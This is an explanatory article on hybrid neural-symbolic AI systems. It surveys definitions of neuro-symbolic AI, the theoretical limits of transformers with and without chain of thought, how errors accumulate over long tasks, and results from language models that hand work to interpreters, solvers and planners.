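# Hybrid neural and symbolic systems, and whether intelligence needs more than one kind of computation

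## Neural, symbolic and mechanical computation

A hybrid AI system divides its work between a neural network and some other kind of computation. A neural network consists of numerical units joined by connections, and training on data usually sets the strengths of those connections, called weights. The other part may be symbolic computation, which applies explicit rules to discrete, structured expressions such as formulas, programs or plans. Or it may be mechanical computation, in which a processor, an interpreter or a numerical simulator executes a fixed procedure exactly, step by step. Researchers call a hybrid with a symbolic part neuro-symbolic, though they disagree about how closely the two parts must work together.

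Such systems are common. According to Scientific American, the chess program Stockfish pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, now often hand part of a task to other software. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe symbolic methods as already central to the most capable models, with solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers helping models in use and supplying signals for their training. It is still disputed whether one large network could do all of this alone or whether general intelligence depends on several kinds of computation. Either answer assumes that we can tell one kind of computation from another.

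### One multiplication done in three ways

Take the product 4,327 × 5,816, which is 25,165,832.

The school method is symbolic. It represents each number as a string of digits, and its rules act on the digits. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) writes the procedure compactly. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, as $x_i$ and $y_j$. Then, in slightly different notation, for each column $k$:

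$$t_k = u_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} x_i\, y_j, \qquad d_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad u_k = \frac{t_k - d_k}{10}$$

Here $t_k$ is the column's total, which is the sum of its digit products and the carry from the previous column; $d_k$ is the digit to write down; and $u_k$ is the new carry. The carry starts at zero. In the rightmost column, 7 × 6 is 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. In the next, 7 × 1 plus 2 × 6 is 19, and the carry makes it 23, so we write 3 and carry 2. The full answer takes sixteen single-digit products and a few carries. People wrote these rules, so the method has no learned part. It is exact and works for numbers of any length. Such rules can also act on expressions that have no numerical value yet. For example, *a* × (*b* + *c*) becomes *a* × *b* + *a* × *c* whatever the letters stand for.

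A processor holds the same numbers as patterns of binary digits, 1000011100111 and 1011010111000. The second pattern contains seven ones, so the product is the sum of seven copies of the first number, each shifted left by the position of one of those ones. The circuits add the copies in an order that the chip's designers fixed. The process doesn't depend on training, and the result is exact as long as it fits into the space the chip reserves for it. For longer numbers, software has to split the work. One could also describe this as following rules on digits, and for plain arithmetic there is little difference between symbolic and mechanical computation. The difference is clearer between a theorem prover and a weather simulator. A theorem prover works on expressions that stand for something, and its rules use the structure of those expressions. A weather simulator steps large arrays of numbers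 forward in time and contains no such expressions.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, instead receives the multiplication problem as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The designers wrote the layer arithmetic and the list of possible tokens, but the network has to learn everything specific to multiplication, including any procedure for carrying, during training. Its answer consists of the most probable digits.

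Carrying makes multiplication hard. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the last digit of the answer depends on one digit product, but the fifth digit from the right depends on thirteen of the sixteen. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that transformers learn each digit of an answer semi-independently, which suits tasks with fewer carries better. Writing out the steps helps only if each step is small enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer network with about 10.6 million weights got the single-digit products right and appended the correct number of zeros, but failed when it had to add as many as nine terms on one line. Its strict score on multi-digit multiplication was 0.0%, although it added two numbers almost perfectly. The layout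 of the problem also matters. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers in a single forward pass, with no written steps, and found that separators make the carries learnable.

Larger language models can multiply longer numbers before they fail. In tests reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), smaller models collapsed at four-digit factors, the strongest stayed above 50% up to eight digits, and all of them failed at fifteen. The wrong answers are often close. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that gave 26,911 for 299 × 89 (the answer is 26,611) and 24,072 for 378 × 64 (24,192). The model solved one of three such problems unaided, and all three when its prompt included rules for extracting and multiplying digits. So a network can carry out a symbolic procedure, though not flawlessly, by writing the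 intermediate steps as text and reading them back, a practice known as chain of thought.

### What separates one paradigm from another

A computational paradigm combines a way of representing information, operations that transform it, and a way of setting the system's behaviour, which may be learning or programming. Paradigms are hard to count because each can run inside another. A neural network's forward pass is a program on a digital chip, so an engineer who inspected only the chip would find only mechanical computation. Conversely, a designer can choose a network's weights so that the network carries out a written program, or even imitates a processor.

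In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels: the function it computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses to compute that function, and the physical hardware. The three multiplications above are all meant to compute the same function, the product of two numbers. They may also share hardware, because one chip can run both the digit rules and the transformer. They differ in representation and algorithm, which is the level at which it makes sense to speak of two paradigms. Marr's levels don't separately cover how a system got its algorithm, so the definition above adds whether the algorithm was learned or written.

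Exactness at one level does not guarantee exactness at the next. When the model answered 26,911, the chip running it had performed an enormous number of multiplications correctly, apart from rounding, but the model still got the user's multiplication wrong. For the same reason, the fact that these systems all run on digital computers does not show whether intelligence needs more than one paradigm. The classification also depends partly on how finely one describes the system. A network that writes out column sums is following symbolic rules if one looks at its text, and doing neural computation if one looks at how it produces each token. To say how many paradigms a system contains, one therefore has to specify both the level and how detailed the description is.

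### One paradigm or several

The classic claim for a single paradigm comes from Newell and Simon's (1975) Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, printed in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions built from symbols; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Its two most important abilities are designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Newell and Simon hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough symbol system can be organised to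 show general intelligence, and by "necessary" that any generally intelligent system, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

They presented this as an empirical generalisation that might be false, and offered three sorts of evidence. They cited twenty years of programs that played chess, scheduled work and solved puzzles as evidence for sufficiency. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology, where programs modelled the steps people reported while thinking aloud over a problem. They also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to build. This third argument has weakened most since then, because large neural networks are now a very specific rival.

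Whether networks refute the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. If any pattern of zeros and ones qualifies, every digital program is a symbol system, and the hypothesis means only that a digital machine can be intelligent. Newell and Simon called it a specific architectural claim that goes beyond the fact that a universal computer can run any computation someone can specify. On their stricter reading, we have to examine a trained network's internal states to find out whether they designate things and combine into expressions.

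Marvin Minsky called the choice between symbolic and neural approaches "simply a wrong question" in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), which *AI Magazine* reprinted in 1991. He argued that symbolic programs work in closed domains but fail where rules have endless exceptions, which was why robots could assemble machinery in a factory but could not help with housework. Neural networks, which he called "connectionist", recognised patterns well but could not search a tree of possibilities, parse a sentence or handle recursion, because they lacked the architecture for an adequate short-term memory. He proposed a system that represents the same thing in several ways, with a management scheme that switches to another representation when one fails. Hearing "Mary gave Jack the book", he said, triggers a visual image, a bodily sense of giving, a script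 of how giving usually goes and assumptions about motives, all at once. He took biology rather than physics as his model because he saw the brain as thousands of specialised subsystems, not the product of a few laws.

Part of Minsky's criticism was specific to the networks of 1990. Later designs have partly fixed the lack of short-term memory, since a language model can write down intermediate results and return to them. His argument from diversity has held up better, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he drew. Thousands of specialised subsystems might all be neural, as the brain's are at the hardware level. To show that intelligence needs several paradigms, one must also show that some subsystems need a different kind of representation and algorithm, and that no network would acquire these by training.

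### Which systems count as neuro-symbolic

Minsky's mixture now has a research field of its own, which has not agreed on its boundaries. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a broad definition, which takes in any method that joins the two kinds of technique so that a system can both learn from data and reason logically. The best-known taxonomy is by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who presented it in a lecture in 2020. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, describe his six types roughly as follows:

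- Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic: symbols go in, a network processes them, and symbols come out, as in machine translation.
- Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine, as a game engine does when it consults a learned evaluation.
- Neuro|Symbolic: a network passes structured output to a symbolic stage.
- Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro: symbolic rules shape the training of a network.
- Neuro_{Symbolic}: a fixed symbolic scheme constrains what a network may predict.
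- Neuro[Symbolic]: a network's architecture contains explicit steps of symbolic reasoning.

The type that includes machine translation would also include any language model, since words are symbols. Even specialists interpret the labels differently. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025), for example, takes Neuro_{Symbolic} to mean producing a network from logical rules.

De Smet and De Raedt want something stricter. In their definition a neuro-symbolic model consists of a logical language and a belief function, usually a neural network, that assigns a weight to every way the world might be. Inference then means computing

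$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \int l(\varphi, \omega)\, b_\theta(\varphi, \omega)\, dm(\omega)$$

where $\varphi$ is a logical sentence, $\omega$ an assignment of values to its symbols, $l$ a function that selects the assignments satisfying the sentence, and $b_\theta$ the belief. The measure $m$ fixes how to add up the results. Their example is the sentence "happiness is only possible with coffee or a publication". A network looks at a camera image and gives a probability for each of happiness, coffee and publication, say 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Three yes-or-no symbols allow eight assignments, and only one breaks the rule: happy, with neither coffee nor publication. If the three are independent, that assignment has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the sentence is true with probability 0.76. De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 existing systems into this form. They concede that it does not insist on a neural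 network, and that it leaves open what makes a semantics truly symbolic.

Mättas and colleagues instead require an explicit symbolic representation whose operators take a direct part in training or inference. They treat tool use without this coupling as "adjacent context". In *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, Schmid excludes every system made of separate interacting modules, arguing that all complex AI systems are modular anyway. This leaves methods that combine neural and symbolic approaches in one component or translate between neural and symbolic forms.

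Three cases show how much these definitions differ. The first is a chatbot that sends arithmetic to a calculator. The second is a Go program such as DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016), in which networks propose moves and estimate who is winning while a search program explores the tree of legal moves. The third is a network whose training penalises answers that break given logical rules.

| | Chatbot with calculator | Go program | Network trained under rules |
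|---|---|---|---|
| Kautz | No type in the original six | Symbolic[Neuro] | Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro |
| De Smet and De Raedt | Outside | Hard to fit: no logical sentence to weigh | Inside |
| Mättas and colleagues | Adjacent, or inside if the model writes a formal expression that the tool executes | Inside | Inside |
| Schmid | Outside, as modular | Outside, as modular | Inside for methods that fuse or translate |

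The chatbot is the contested case, and coding agents raise the same dispute on a larger scale because they write and run whole programs. Kautz has moved towards accepting tool use as symbolic integration. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page presents the topic as giving language models formal reasoning tools, and lists his 2025 article "Tools Are All You Need". *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, also accepts tool use as valid symbolic integration but criticises current practice as unprincipled. A model may skip the tool and make up an answer, translate the problem wrongly, or ignore a correct result. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) similarly criticises how models choose tools and combine their results.

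The strict definitions are a poor guide to whether one kind of computation is enough. They include a network trained under rules, even though it may run afterwards with no symbolic part. Marra and colleagues point out that the penalties used in such training do not guarantee that later outputs obey the rules. Most of the strict definitions exclude the chatbot, even though an exact procedure does part of its work every time it calls the calculator. The wider term, hybrid system, captures that difference better.

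### Four senses of "requires"

The claim that intelligence requires several paradigms can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own evidence.

The claim that intelligence needs more than one kind of computation can be a claim about computability, meaning that no network of a given type could compute the required function, whatever its weights. Only mathematics can settle this, either by proving that no such network exists or by constructing one. A failed training run has no bearing on it. Newell and Simon noted that Turing's machine can do whatever any other computer can, though it uses different amounts of space and time, so limits of this kind have to come from restrictions such as a fixed number of layers or a finite memory.

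Training may not find a function that some network could compute. Evidence about learnability comes from experiments with a stated architecture, data set and training method, preferably tested on inputs unlike those in training. A failure shows only that the network did not learn the task under those conditions, whereas one success refutes the claim that it cannot. In the work on separators, for example, changing the conditions made a hard-to-learn part of multiplication learnable.

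Researchers can use measurement and complexity theory to compare how much time, energy, memory and data each approach needs for the same result. A chip multiplies two four-digit numbers in one instruction, while a large language model performs billions of multiplications to write each piece of the answer. Marra and colleagues say that solvers for logical constraints can handle millions of variables, and they hypothesize that explicit rules might let smaller networks learn from less data. Symbolic methods can also require a lot of computation. The coffee example needed eight assignments, but thirty yes-or-no symbols allow more than a billion, and no known method avoids such growth in every case.

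Reliability concerns how often a system errs and whether anyone can bound the error in advance. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested language models on adding two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. Most of the models dated from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a model that answers all 100 problems correctly could have a true error rate of about 3%, so testing alone cannot give the same assurance as a proof that an adder is correct. That proof covers only the adder, and the model still has to pass it the right numbers.

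Minsky argues mainly from learnability and reliability. He holds that some knowledge is hard to capture in rules, and that a mind with only one method cannot recover when that method fails. Newell and Simon make a different kind of claim when they call symbols "necessary" for general intelligence. Their claim is about what intelligent systems are, regardless of how well they learn or how much they cost. A single generally intelligent machine without symbols, in their sense of the word, would refute it, even if the machine were slow, expensive and prone to arithmetic errors.

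## What neural networks can compute in one pass and over many steps

A transformer's layers run in order because each one needs the output of the one before it. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. A longer input gives every layer more to compute but adds no layers, so a network with 80 layers does 80 rounds of work in a forward pass whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

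For some problems a fixed number of rounds is enough. For example, a single count of all the ballots shows whether a candidate has a majority. Tracking a ball under five shuffled cups is harder. The obvious method follows a long list of instructions ("swap the second and fifth cups") one at a time. A parallel method merges neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions and twenty for a million, so a long enough list needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform. Nobody has proved that this growth is unavoidable.

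### The limits of a single forward pass

Complexity theorists study such limits using circuits. Lance Fortnow's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025) describes a circuit as fixed hardware made of gates, in contrast to a program that runs step by step. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by threshold circuits with polynomially many gates and constant depth. Polynomially many means at most $n^c$ gates for inputs of n bits, where c is fixed. Constant depth means that the longest path from an input to the output does not grow with the length of the input. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three" outputs 0 on 110011, which has four 1s.

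Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only TC⁰ problems in one forward pass. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth with threshold gates can solve. The proof assumes that the network stores numbers with precision proportional to log n for an input of n tokens. For a million tokens, that is a small multiple of twenty bits, enough to record any position in the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how such proofs work. They replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, then join the layers together. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the total depth. The circuits include threshold gates because attention, which combines information from different tokens, averages over the whole input. If the precision is constant instead, the network can solve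 only AC⁰ problems, which circuits of fixed depth can solve without threshold gates and which do not include deciding a majority vote.

TC⁰ includes multiplication of whole numbers of any length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can compute everything in the class if their internal vectors can grow polynomially with the input. So the TC⁰ limit does not explain why the language models tested in *Beyond Accuracy* failed at multiplication with fifteen-digit factors.

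Most complexity theorists believe that neither the cup problem nor Horn satisfiability is in TC⁰. Horn satisfiability asks whether a set of facts and simple if–then rules is free of contradiction. Each conclusion may trigger another rule, so the chain of deductions can be as long as the list of rules. Every problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, reduces to Horn satisfiability. If TC⁰ contained Horn satisfiability, it would contain all of P. Merrill and Sabharwal give solving systems of linear equations as another example of a problem likely to be outside TC⁰.

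It is still unknown whether TC⁰ equals P. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), strong lower bounds are unknown even for threshold circuits of depth three. In November 2026 Anthropic proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP. The proof shows that circuits limited to addition and multiplication need more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. But Fortnow points out in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes.

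One unconditional limit is that no fixed transformer with logarithmic precision can compute the permanent of matrices of every size in one pass. This follows from two results. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a stricter version of TC⁰, in which a very fast procedure must be able to describe the circuits. David Chiang has since shown that transformers with logarithmic precision fall within that version.

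All these limits concern inputs that grow without bound, so a given network may still solve every case small enough to matter in practice. Engineers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the hardware processes the tokens in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel architecture would face similar limits. They also suggest, without evidence, that these limits might help learning by ruling out some bad solutions.

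### Writing the steps down

When a language model writes a token and reads it back, it runs all its layers again on an input that depends on the previous run, so a chain of thought adds serial steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested small transformers on a version of the cup problem, which required combining a sequence of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing, but it rose sharply when the networks wrote down partial results.

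How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that some transformer solves by writing t tokens. The tilde means that logarithmic factors do not count.

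| Written tokens, for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need logarithmic memory |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cup problem, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

The first inclusion rests on a construction in which a transformer simulates a Turing machine. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move. The transformer has no room for the tape, so it writes a log of the machine's actions, one token per step. Suppose the head starts at cell 0, and the log shows that the machine wrote 1 and moved right, wrote 0 and moved right, then wrote 1 and moved left. To find the symbol now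 under the head, the network adds up the moves (1 + 1 − 1 = 1), which puts the head at cell 1. It then finds the last step at which the head was at that cell. The machine wrote 0 there in the second step, so the head now reads 0.

Attention makes this lookup awkward because it computes averages and not sums. After three moves the average move is 1/3, while after the first move it was 1, even though the head is at cell 1 both times. Merrill and Sabharwal pair the average with 1/i, where i is the number of moves, and normalise the result:

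$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y)}{\lVert (x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y) \rVert}$$

The pairs (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1) give the same vector because normalisation removes the common factor. Two such vectors have an inner product of 1 exactly when the positions match, so attention can find the right step.

This construction assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, including the written steps. It also assumes that each attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, and that the network can normalise part of a vector at a time. The most important assumption in practice is that every earlier token stays readable, because real models have a fixed context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention, which language models use, can also simulate any Turing machine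 if the chain of thought has no length limit.

### The cost of imitating a computer

A Turing machine is slower than an ordinary computer because its head has to pass over every cell on the way to a distant one, whereas an ordinary computer can read any memory address directly. So if a program takes t steps on an ordinary computer, a transformer that imitates a Turing machine may need about t² tokens to run it.

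Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) showed how to avoid most of this overhead in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*. Their transformers record each change to memory as an address and a new value, then look up the most recent entry for the address they need. A program of t steps then takes on the order of t·log²(n + t) tokens, or t·log(n + t) if it does no multiplication or division. The second figure is the best any chain of ordinary tokens can achieve, because a token can hold only a fixed amount of information. Their first construction needs a wider network for longer inputs. Two others keep the width fixed. One passes vectors instead of words from step to step, and the other adds a recurrent layer, which carries a running state along the text.

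An ordinary computer sorts a million items in about 20 million steps, which takes well under a second. Ignoring constant factors, a model could need 20 trillion tokens to do the same job by way of a Turing machine, and about 500 million to do it directly. The 2026 result therefore removes a large theoretical inefficiency but leaves a strong practical reason for a model to hand the sorting to a tool.

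### One model or an agent with memory

The proofs so far let the network's precision or width grow with the input, but a deployed model has a fixed size and precision. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single model of this kind can do arithmetic correctly on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers. With finite precision, the numbers that encode positions eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero, so beyond some length the model cannot tell all these sums apart.

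Unlimited precision does not remove the problem entirely. In the transformers that Qiao and colleagues analysed, changing one token before the last in an input of length n changes the final output by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the network. For long inputs this approaches zero, although a single digit can change the answer to a sum. A model therefore cannot keep a fixed margin of confidence in the right answer at every length. The bound leaves open whether it could still be right by ever smaller margins.

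The same paper proves that an agent can simulate any Turing machine, even with finite precision. The agent consists of one transformer that decides what to do next, another that does it, a memory, and simple tools that read and update the memory. Each of the agent's cycles simulates one step of the machine. The theorem mainly shows that external memory is enough to remove the limit. A Turing machine is itself a finite table of rules attached to an unlimited memory, so a small lookup table could replace the transformers.

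Qiao and colleagues also compared the two arrangements on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The single model had to answer in one response, though it could write out its reasoning. In the agent, the model chose and calculated one operation at a time, and the software put each result back into the expression without doing any arithmetic. With 30 operators, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air.

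Across all lengths, GLM4.5-air scored 72.9% alone and 83.4% as an agent. Its mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as invalid formatting rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better or even did worse, because it had more steps that could go wrong. All three models are well behind the current best. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of external memory from the effect of many more model calls, since the agent had both.

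### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Most of these theorems concern what a network can compute, not what it can learn. Qiao and colleagues do have one result about training, which shows that under certain conditions a randomly trained transformer has probability zero of doing arithmetic correctly at every length by a fixed step-by-step method. But a network that is right up to a million digits and wrong beyond that also fails by this standard.

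Researchers study length generalisation by training a network on short problems and testing it on longer ones, to see whether it has learned a procedure or something that works only at familiar lengths. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. They gave each digit a learned label for its place in the number, so the network could easily line up the digits it had to add. Their best networks reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums after one day of training on a single graphics processor.

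*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reports that transformers trained to add numbers of up to 40 digits could add numbers of up to 100 digits. Success depended on how the problem was written out and how the network encoded positions. It also varied widely between training runs that differed only in the initial random weights or the order of the examples. Networks with the same architecture both succeeded and failed, so the architecture was capable of the task and the failures came from training.

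In both experiments, the researchers built part of the school method of addition into the input. That weakens any claim that networks discover such procedures unaided, but the trained networks still added the numbers without a symbolic component.

### How errors accumulate

Even a network that has learned the right procedure may make mistakes when carrying it out. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. Its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is then $p^n$. With p = 0.999, that is about 37% for 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 steps.

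Checking the model's work improves these figures. If a checker catches 99% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model retries each rejected step, a wrong step gets through about once in 100,000 steps. The chance of completing 1,000 steps then rises from 37% to 99%. If the checker tests only the finished answer, but does so perfectly, the model needs fewer than three attempts on average for 1,000 steps. For 10,000 steps it needs about 22,000 attempts, so long tasks need checks along the way.

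When no checker exists, the model can try each step three times and take the majority answer. If its mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong at most about three times in a million, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is at least 99.7%. But if a tenth of the mistakes recur on every attempt, voting cannot remove them, and the chance falls to about 90%.

In practice, a model's mistakes depend on one another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a complete plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes once their context contained earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect. For the others, the simple formula overestimates success on long tasks, because p declines.

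### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Apple researchers set off a public argument about such failures in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on four puzzles whose size they could vary: Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

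The researchers compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, with similar models that answer more directly. The direct models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well within their token limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The number of moves did not fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually solved Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11.

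Alex Lawsen and the AI model Claude Opus replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce, and that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. When they asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, models wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained errors, but the objection about unsolvable puzzles was sound.

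The output limit explains only part of the result. At roughly ten tokens a move, a twelve-disc solution fits within Apple's 64,000-token limit, yet accuracy had already collapsed at about ten discs. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) let models solve the puzzle in stages, but the models still struggled at around eight discs. However, models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers when the puzzles had solutions.

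Accumulating error could produce much of the collapse. A model that gets 99% of its moves right solves the five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disc puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle almost never. The success rate drops sharply because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so the drop need not mean that the model reasons differently about large puzzles. But this calculation cannot explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, or why they failed at such a short River Crossing puzzle.

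Later systems completed much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, released two months after Apple's paper, could carry out more than 1,000 steps of their running-total task in a single response. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a small language model and gave it the strategy. Each call to the model produced one move. Ordinary software discarded malformed answers and counted the rest as votes until one move led by a set margin. The result is evidence that a hybrid system can complete very long tasks through decomposition and voting, but it doesn't show that a single chain of thought could do the same.

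### What universality settles

With enough precision, memory and written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a computer can, so in principle it can perform any task that a symbolic program can. This is only weak evidence that transformers could be intelligent, because some very simple machines can also compute anything a computer can, and nobody expects them to become intelligent. It also leaves open whether a transformer can learn a given task, how much computation it would need, and how reliable it would be.

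Universality also does not show that one paradigm is enough. In the proofs, the transformer becomes universal by writing discrete symbols and applying fixed rules to them, as a Turing machine does. This computation is symbolic at Marr's level of representation and algorithm.

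## Handing a problem to an interpreter or solver

Instead of writing out a long computation, a language model can write a short program, have ordinary software run it and read the output. The model interprets the request, and the software does the part that has to be exact. Brooker (2025), in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, applied this idea to the dispute over Tower of Hanoi. He had his employer's coding tool, Kiro, build a version of the game, and argued that whether a language model can solve such puzzles alone matters less than whether systems built with language models can.

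### From words to a program and back

Suppose a user gives a language model this puzzle. Ana, Ben, Cho and Dev each give one talk, one after another. Ana speaks before Ben. Cho speaks neither first nor last. Dev speaks immediately after Ben. In what order do they speak?

The network first has to choose a representation. It can use the letters a, b, c and d for the four people's places in the programme, each a different number from 1 to 4. Then it turns each sentence into a condition and writes a program:

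```python
from itertools import permutations

for a, b, c, d in permutations([1, 2, 3, 4]):
    if a < b and c not in (1, 4) and d == b + 1:
        print(a, b, c, d)
```

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes this text to a Python interpreter. The interpreter tries all 24 possible orders, finds one that meets the conditions and prints `1 3 2 4`. The harness adds that line to the network's input. The network matches the numbers to the names and outputs the order Ana, Cho, Ben, Dev.

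The network could also send the conditions to a solver, without specifying how to search. Dev comes right after Ben, so Ben cannot be last, and Ana comes before Ben, so Ben cannot be first. If Ben were second, Ana would be first and Dev third, leaving Cho last, which is not allowed. So Ben is third, and the other places follow. With four speakers, the two methods are equally practical. Twenty speakers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, too many to try one by one, but a solver can often rule out most of these without listing them.

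The solution to some problems is a series of actions, such as a robot's route through a warehouse. For these problems, the network writes a planning description, which gives the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

### The first systems

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested the program-writing version in *PAL* (program-aided language models) by giving school word problems to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Codex got 65.6% right when it reasoned in words and 72.0% when it wrote Python for an interpreter to run. When the researchers put much larger numbers into the same problems, accuracy fell to 23.1% in words but only to 61.2% with Python. Only the numbers had changed, so most of the extra errors in words probably came from the arithmetic.

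*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used solvers instead. The model translated a problem into a formal language, and if the solver returned an error message, the model could revise its translation. Across five tests of logical reasoning, this improved on chain of thought by an average of 18.4%. On one of the tests, however, GPT-4 scored about 99% with chain of thought and 83% with a solver.

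In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose a plan, then used outside software to check it and send back any faults for another attempt. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems about stacking blocks, compared with about a third in earlier tests without feedback. It solved only about 10% when the researchers replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones, although the logic of the problems was the same. The checker worked equally well on both versions, but it could only reject bad plans, and GPT-4 rarely proposed a good one after the words were changed.

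The input can also be an image. Scientific American describes a system by Jiayuan Mao that uses a neural network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, and that hers needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, her system still reaches 92%. Here the symbolic part mainly reduces the amount of training data needed, since a purely neural system can reach the same accuracy with enough examples.

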